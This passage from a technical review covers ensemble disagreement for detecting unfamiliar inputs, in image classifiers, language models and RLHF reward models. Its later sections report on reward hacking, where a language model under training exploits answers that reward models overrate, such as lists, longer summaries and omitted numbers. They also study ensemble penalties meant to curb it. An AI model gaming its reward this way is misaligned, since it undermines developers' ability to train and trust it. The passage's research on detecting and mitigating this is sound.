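A reward for disagreement applies only to the inputs in the unlabelled set. On other inputs, the members are as unconstrained as in an ordinary ensemble. If the clinic's unlabelled photographs include carpets but no clothing, the ensemble's members will learn to disagree about carpets but may still agree confidently about a shirt. Similarly, a network could learn to predict a different class from the others at (20, 0) without changing its prediction at (−20, 0).

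An ensemble trained to disagree on unlabelled data can also disagree on similar inputs. The CIFAR-100 classes in Pagliardini and colleagues' test weren't in their unlabelled data, but both collections contain small photographs of animals and objects. The test doesn't show whether an ensemble trained to disagree on photographs would also disagree on X-rays, which have much less in common with them.

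Very unusual unlabelled inputs can create a new shortcut. If they all show carpets, the second member can learn to reverse its answer when it detects carpet and keep using the ruler otherwise. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails to diversify features when learning which set an input came from is easier than learning a different feature.

Timing also matters for Țifrea and colleagues' method, because the first patient with a new disease may receive a confident diagnosis before the hospital retrains the ensemble on that week's batch.

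### Making members look at different parts of a picture

Dereka, Karpukhin and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying Deep Ensembles*, try to diversify features without unlabelled data. They compute a saliency map for each member, which estimates how much each part of a picture contributes to its prediction. Training then minimises

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} L_m + \lambda \cdot \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(S_i, S_j)$$

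where $L_m$ is member $m$'s cross-entropy loss, $S_m$ is its saliency map and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If two members look only at the ruler, their maps have a cosine similarity of 1. If one looks only at the ruler and the other only at the mole, the similarity is 0.

The reported gains on OOD data come from two changes. Dereka and colleagues train the members differently, and they also average the members' logits and use the largest average as the score. Like averaged Energy, this score keeps the overall level of the logits. Their usual baseline is an ordinary ensemble, which averages probabilities. The table separates the two changes and gives near-OOD and far-OOD AUROCs.

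| Training data | Ordinary ensemble, averaged probabilities | Ordinary ensemble, averaged logits | Different saliency maps, averaged logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.925 / 0.983 | 0.935 / 0.993 | 0.962 / 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.911 / 0.936 | 0.917 / 0.944 | 0.919 / 0.946 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.826 / 0.806 | 0.834 / 0.820 | 0.837 / 0.824 |
| ImageNet | 0.750 / 0.827 | 0.752 / 0.858 | 0.753 / 0.860 |

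On datasets other than the handwritten digits, most of the improvement comes from averaging logits, which needs no new training. On ImageNet, for example, averaging accounts for 0.031 of the 0.033 gain on far-OOD data. The saliency penalty also barely changed how much the ImageNet members' predictions differed on familiar test pictures, since members can use different parts of a picture and still predict the same class.

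### When forced disagreement does harm

When two classifiers give different labels, at least one is wrong. If each is wrong on 5% of familiar inputs, they can disagree on at most 10% of those inputs, so training that makes them disagree more often than that must make them less accurate. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, by Abe and colleagues, reports that pushing large networks to disagree can harm accuracy.

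Dereka and colleagues' comparison includes an older method, adaptive diversity promoting, which makes ensemble members assign different probabilities to the wrong classes. On ImageNet, it raised the average member's error rate from 25.4% to 34.6%. The ensemble's error rate hardly changed, going from 24.8% to 24.9%, because averaging cancelled the additional mistakes. The method did not improve far-OOD detection, where AUROC went from 0.827 to 0.826.

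Methods that reward disagreement only on unlabelled inputs partly avoid this conflict, because ensemble members can disagree about a photo of a carpet and still diagnose moles correctly. But if the unlabelled set also contains familiar inputs, these methods reward disagreement on those too, which is why Țifrea and colleagues need to stop training early.

### Do cheaper ensembles still disagree?

Five large networks are expensive to train and store, so several methods let members share most of their weights. BatchEnsemble gives each member two short lists of numbers, $r_i$ and $s_i$, which rescale the rows and columns of a shared weight matrix $W$:

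$$W_i = W \circ (r_i s_i^\top)$$

The symbol $\circ$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate networks need 4 million weights, while BatchEnsemble needs 1.008 million.

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) found that BatchEnsemble's members were nearly identical. When the models were trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers were the OOD data, the AUROC for OOD detection was 0.888 for BatchEnsemble, 0.893 for a single network and 0.924 for a deep ensemble.

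Singular Value Ensembles start from a network that has already trained on a large general dataset. They decompose each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part detects one pattern $v_i$ in its input and responds with a pattern $u_i$, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ sets the strength of the response. All members share the patterns, but each learns its own strengths, starting from slightly different random values. Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* that these separate strengths usually add less than 1% to the number of parameters, although each prediction still requires a separate calculation for every member.

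They trained on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as near-OOD data. In a single run, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.827 for the Singular Value Ensemble and 0.825 for a deep ensemble. Both cheap methods produced far less disagreement than the deep ensembles in the same experiments:

| Experiment | Ensemble | Average disagreement, familiar | Average disagreement, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.277 |
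| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | BatchEnsemble | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble | 0.110 | 0.354 |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | Singular Value Ensemble | 0.007 | 0.026 |

On OOD images, the members of the Singular Value Ensemble disagreed about one-fourteenth as much as those of the deep ensemble, but it ranked the images just as well. Low average disagreement alone therefore doesn't show that a lightweight ensemble has failed.

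Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small fraction of the weight combinations available to separate networks. The same is true of Singular Value Ensembles, so this restriction alone doesn't explain BatchEnsemble's poor result. The starting network and training may matter more. In Turkoglu and colleagues' test, which scored inputs by the top probability of the averaged prediction, BatchEnsemble had an AUROC of 0.788, close to the deep ensemble's 0.792 and above a single network's 0.766.

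Making members more different eventually lowers accuracy. On a flower dataset, starting the singular values about 1% apart gave a mutual information of 0.039 nats and an accuracy of 94.8%. Starting them about 10% apart raised the mutual information to 0.106 nats but cut accuracy to 76.3%.

### Which remedies prevent confident agreement?

Ensemble members can agree confidently on far-OOD inputs because of extreme values or because they all respond to the same misleading feature. The table shows how each remedy should affect these two causes, based on how the remedy works. Few of the experiments tested these effects directly.

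| Remedy | Extreme values | Shared misleading feature |
|---|---|---|
| Random prior functions | Help only in directions the data leave open | No direct effect |
| Repulsion between members | No direct effect | Helps only if members happen to separate by feature |
| Disagreement on unlabelled inputs | Helps on similar inputs | Helps if the unlabelled inputs separate the features |
| Different saliency maps | No direct effect | Helps if other features also predict the label |
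| Cheap ensembles | No direct effect | No direct effect, and members share more of the network |
| Distance from the training data | Helps if the features preserve the distance | Helps if other features look unusual |

Distance is the only one of these that can flag an input on which every member agrees. DDU, the method of Mukhoti and colleagues, is one example. After training a single network, it fits a normal distribution to the features of each class and calculates how common a new input's features $z$ are:

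$$q(z) = \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c)$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the share of training examples in class $c$, and $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ are the mean and covariance of that class's features. A low density means the input is unfamiliar. The entropy of the network's prediction separately indicates whether a familiar input is ambiguous.

Suppose the two clusters in the linear example have a standard deviation of 0.2 in each direction, and the features are $x_1$ and $x_2$. The input (20, 0) is then 95 standard deviations from the nearest cluster, so its density is practically zero, even though all five classifiers give it a melanoma probability of almost 1. If the features leave out $x_2$, however, the input (1, 20) has the same features as a typical melanoma. DDU restricts how much the network's layers can distort distances, to help prevent this kind of feature collapse.

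DDU, which uses a single network, matched a deep ensemble in the comparison by Paplhám and colleagues. Distance was less reliable on near-OOD data in tests by Țifrea and colleagues, which included the Mahalanobis score, another distance computed from a network's features. On the three far-OOD tests, the score's AUROC was 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.84 to 0.97 for an ordinary ensemble. With half of CIFAR-10's classes as near-OOD data, its AUROC was 0.79, about the same as the ensemble's 0.80, even though the researchers had tuned the score using known OOD examples. When they tuned the score on the unlabelled batch instead, its AUROC fell to 0.64.

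A clinic could therefore use distance to detect photographs of carpets and an ensemble's entropy to help detect unfamiliar diseases, flagging a photograph when either score is high. But if each detector wrongly flagged 5% of familiar photographs, the two together could wrongly flag as many as 10%.

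## Does disagreement work for language models and reward models?

Classifiers in an ensemble choose from the same fixed list of classes, so their predictions are easy to compare. Comparing language models' outputs is harder because two texts can mean the same thing without sharing any words. Training several language models from scratch also costs far more than training several image classifiers. Researchers therefore usually build ensembles from models that different companies have already trained, or from several versions of one pretrained model, meaning one already trained on a large collection of general text. Versions of one pretrained model start with the same knowledge and gaps, so they may disagree less often.

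Researchers also use a different test for language models, typically judging an uncertainty score by how well it separates right answers from wrong ones (Bakman, Kang and colleagues, 2025, *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*). A score can pass this test by flagging wrong answers to familiar questions and accepting right answers to unfamiliar ones, so the test doesn't measure novelty. Testing for novelty would require access to the training data, which is usually unavailable even for supposedly open models (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026, *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*). Better evidence about unfamiliar inputs comes from reward models, which score a language model's answers during training.

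### Comparing answers by meaning

One way to compare texts is to sort them into classes. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) sample several answers to a question and group those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" count as one answer. They treat the share of samples in each group as its probability. Suppose two models each answer a question about a poet's birthplace ten times. One answers York nine times and Leeds once, and the other does the reverse. The ensemble entropy is 0.69 nats, the mean member entropy is 0.33, and the mutual information is 0.37.

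Many methods sample only one model and treat consistent answers as a sign of confidence. This fails when the model repeats the same mistake. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 50 samples per question from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on graduate-level science questions with four options. At least 80% of the samples agreed on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. A smaller version of the model was less consistent and slightly more accurate.

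### Adding other models' answers

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, try to catch such mistakes by comparing a model's answers with those of other models. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and use the embeddings to calculate a similarity $s$ between any two answers. If the model under test gives answers $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and model $i$ of $m$ comparison models gives $r^{(i)}_1, \dots, r^{(i)}_n$, then

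$$A = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,j} s(r_k, r_j), \qquad T = 1 - \frac{1}{m n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{k,j} s\big(r_k, r^{(i)}_j\big), \qquad E = T - A$$

$A$ measures how much the model's answers differ from each other, and $T$ measures how much they differ from the comparison models' answers. The difference, $E = T - A$, is the disagreement that the model's own inconsistency doesn't explain. Hamidieh and colleagues call $A$ aleatoric and $E$ epistemic, although a model's answers may also vary because it hasn't learned the right one.

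| Model under test | Comparison models | $A$ | $E$ | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats one wrong answer | Give different answers (similarity 0.3) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Repeats one wrong answer | Repeat the same wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Varies its answers (similarity 0.4) | Vary theirs in the same way | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

Unlike mutual information, $E$ can be negative. Suppose similarity is 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise. If the model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, and every comparison model always gives the first, $A$ is 0.48, $T$ is 0.40 and $E$ is −0.08.

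Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models from different companies, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 100 prompts from each of ten tasks. To keep the comparison fair, they calculated $A$ from ten answers by one model and $T$ from two answers by each of the five. A larger language model judged which answers were right. The AUROC here is the probability that a wrong answer scores higher than a right one. The table gives averages over the five models for six of the ten tasks.

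| Task | $A$ | $E$ | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions (HotpotQA) | 0.582 | 0.654 | 0.733 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 0.659 | 0.774 | 0.800 |
| German–English translation (WMT16) | 0.742 | 0.704 | 0.867 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.774 | 0.600 | 0.817 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.617 | 0.529 | 0.651 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.533 | 0.541 | 0.557 |

$T$ had a higher average AUROC than $A$ on all ten tasks, even though $E$ alone was close to chance on several. $E$ was most useful for confident answers. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest $A$, wrong answers had clearly higher $E$ than right ones, and this gap narrowed as $A$ rose. This resembles the ImageNet-O result, where mutual information worked best on images that each classifier was confident about.

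Sampling one model more often helped less than adding answers from other models. In a separate comparison on trivia, going from 5 to 20 answers raised the AUROC of $A$ for one model, Granite, only from 0.73 to 0.74, while a single answer from each of the five models gave 0.90. On trivia, smaller models also helped to find mistakes by a model with 32 billion parameters, so the other models don't have to be better. Copies of the same model with noise added to their weights helped less overall than models from other companies.

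Across the tasks, $E$ detected errors better when the models tended to get the same questions right (a correlation of 0.72). When only one model answers a question correctly, its disagreement with the others wrongly suggests an error. Summaries cause a similar problem because two good summaries of the same article can differ a lot.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a comparison that takes less compute. A second model calculates how improbable each word of the first model's answer is, without writing an answer of its own. If the words are improbable on average, that suggests a mistake.

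### Mistakes that language models share

Comparing models can't reveal a mistake that all of them make, and models often share mistakes on multiple-choice tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

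Models from different companies can share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two models, from Google and Writer, that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated connection. More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes. If that pattern continues, disagreement may catch a smaller share of mistakes as models improve.

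Multiple-choice tests probably overstate how often models agree on wrong answers. With four options, two models that each pick a wrong answer at random will agree a third of the time. Written answers can be wrong in many more ways, which may be why disagreement still detected confident errors in the tests by Hamidieh and colleagues.

### Questions with several right answers

Tomov and colleagues prove that disagreement is informative when a question has one right answer. Mutual information can be high only if the averaged prediction is spread over more than one answer, so the right answer can't have an average probability near 1. With two possible answers, a mutual information of 0.62 nats means neither has an average probability above about 0.69.

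The guarantee no longer holds when a question has several right answers. For example, one of their questions asks for an essential component of the fire triangle, which could be heat, fuel or oxygen. Suppose each of three models always gives a different one of these answers. Their mutual information is then ln 3, the maximum for three models, even though every answer is right.

To test this, Tomov and colleagues added estimated answer distributions to two sets of ambiguous questions, MAQA and AmbigQA. They estimated each distribution by counting how often English Wikipedia supports each answer. For a question about the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29 in their data. They defined a model's epistemic uncertainty as the KL divergence of this distribution from the model's own. They then measured how often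 each score put two questions in the same order as this divergence did, where 0.5 is chance.

| Questions | Mutual information of three models | Entropy of one model's grouped answers |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (one right answer) | 0.85 to 0.87 | 0.73 to 0.91 |
| AmbigQA with estimated distributions | 0.58 to 0.60 | 0.57 to 0.67 |
| MAQA with estimated distributions | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.52 to 0.59 |

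Mutual information therefore fell to chance on MAQA but still gave a weak signal on AmbigQA. The ranges cover six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, and the ensembles combined three designs.

This test measures error as divergence from the Wikipedia distribution, so it doesn't show whether disagreement finds wrong answers. A model that gives oxygen a probability of 0.98, and heat and fuel 0.01 each, would almost always answer the fire-triangle question correctly, but its divergence would be about 2.2 nats, a large error by this measure. The Wikipedia counts also only approximate the true distribution, as Tomov and colleagues acknowledge, though counts from other collections of text gave similar results.

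Other evidence suggests that ambiguity also makes wrong answers harder to detect. On the original AmbigQA, Hamidieh and colleagues' $E$ separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of only 0.52, although adding it to $A$ raised the AUROC from 0.716 to 0.753. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that correct answers get higher uncertainty scores when a question has several valid answers, so their scores overlap more with those of wrong answers. When the question itself is unclear, a model may instead settle on one interpretation and answer consistently, so its uncertainty score is low despite the ambiguity.

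### Reward models and unfamiliar answers

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score, $r$. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

The language model then trains to write answers with high scores. As it changes, its answers become less like those that people compared, so the reward model scores increasingly unfamiliar inputs. Training also steers the language model towards any answers that the reward model overrates, a problem called reward hacking or overoptimisation. This makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect than a photo of a carpet sent to a skin classifier by accident.

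Disagreement between reward models is usually measured as the variance of their scores, because each model gives a single number instead of a set of probabilities. For this to work, the scores need a common baseline. If one model scores two answers 2 and 1, and another scores them 12 and 11, both predict a 73% chance that people prefer the first, yet their scores are ten points apart. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, address this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

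### Penalties for disagreement

An early method subtracts the variance from the average score. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, calculate the reward for an answer as

$$R = \bar r - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (r_m - \bar r)^2$$

where $r_m$ is the score from member $m$, $\bar r$ is the average score and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. They also tried using the lowest score from any member.

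| Scores from five members | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5, 5, 5, 0, 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Both cautious rules rank the disputed second answer below the first. None of the rules helps if the third answer is bad and all five members overrate it.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives adjusted rewards from a distribution over possible scores. One approach it uses, robust optimisation, plans for an unfavourable shift in that distribution. In a standard version, the shift from $p$ to $q$ carries a cost proportional to their KL divergence:

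$$\min_q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_q[r] + \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \Big\} = -\frac{1}{\tau} \ln \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-\tau r}\big]$$

For a normal distribution, this equals the average minus $\tau/2$ times the variance, which is Coste and colleagues' penalty with $\lambda = \tau/2$.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models from one pretrained model, changing only the random seed. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement, and in some tests they reversed 25% of the training labels to imitate human disagreement. They first used best-of-*n* selection, which generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Both cautious rules prevented overoptimisation, even with 12,500 answers per prompt. Final quality was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy.

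With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Preventing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered quality.

With clean labels, averaging the scores improved best-of-*n* selection about as much as using their disagreement did, though averaging still led to overoptimisation when labels were noisy. Eisenstein and colleagues later found only small differences between ways of combining scores, and the plain average was usually the best or close to it. As in Xia and Bouganis's ImageNet tests, an ensemble can help by averaging out its members' mistakes even when their disagreement adds little.

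### What shared pretraining hides

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much pretraining matters. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. From each language model they trained five reward models per task, giving 25 for each task and size. On familiar data, the 25 had nearly the same accuracy. For the largest models summarising Reddit posts, accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

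The reward models differed much more on answers that one of them had selected. When one picked the best of several answers, others from the same pretraining run also scored that answer highly, but those from different runs scored it significantly lower. Two reward models from different runs disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time.

Disagreement also grew during reinforcement learning. As the language model changed, the reward models' rankings of its answers became less correlated, especially when the reward models came from different pretraining runs. This is direct evidence that disagreement can rise as inputs become less familiar. But the correlations are averages over many answers, so they don't show how reliably disagreement would flag a single unfamiliar answer.

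The more varied ensembles also gave better results. In best-of-*n* selection on the Reddit task, answers chosen by the largest single reward models beat the original model's answers 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% for an ensemble from five. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data scored these comparisons, so it may share some of the ensembles' mistakes. A separate language model used as a judge found more reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

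Even ensembles from different pretraining runs failed to prevent some exploits. In a test of helpful conversation, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the human data were lists, but after reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about half of the language model's answers were. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, while summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. In each case, all the members rewarded the change, so their disagreement gave no useful warning. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training had moved the answers into regions where every reward model extrapolated in the same wrong way, just as the five linear classifiers all gave the same confident prediction for the input (20, 0).

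### Cheaper reward ensembles

Pretraining five models separately, as Eisenstein and colleagues did for their best ensembles, is rarely affordable, so the members of most reward ensembles have more in common. A common shortcut is to add several small output layers, called heads, to one pretrained model. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three heads on one model gave results similar to those of three full reward models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained only 20,480 parameters in the heads of a two-billion-parameter model, and the heads still disagreed on standard test prompts. But if the shared features leave out a difference between two answers, none of the heads can detect it.

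*RewardUQ* (2026) compared common ways of measuring a reward model's uncertainty and found that model size and the choice of starting model mattered most. It recommends starting from a model already tuned for scoring answers. It evaluated the accuracy and calibration of the models' preference predictions, so its results don't show which method best detects unfamiliar answers.

Some researchers assume that disagreement detects out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), a study of reward hacking, uses disagreement between three reward models trained on resampled data as a proxy for OOD inputs.

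Others avoid ensembles because they take too much compute. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a single reward model to predict a range for each score, and treats a wide range as a sign of uncertainty. The method guarantees how often the range contains the true score, but such guarantees normally assume that new answers resemble those used to set the ranges, which stops being true as the language model changes. Eisenstein and colleagues instead recommend studying methods that directly represent how far the answers have moved from the preference data.
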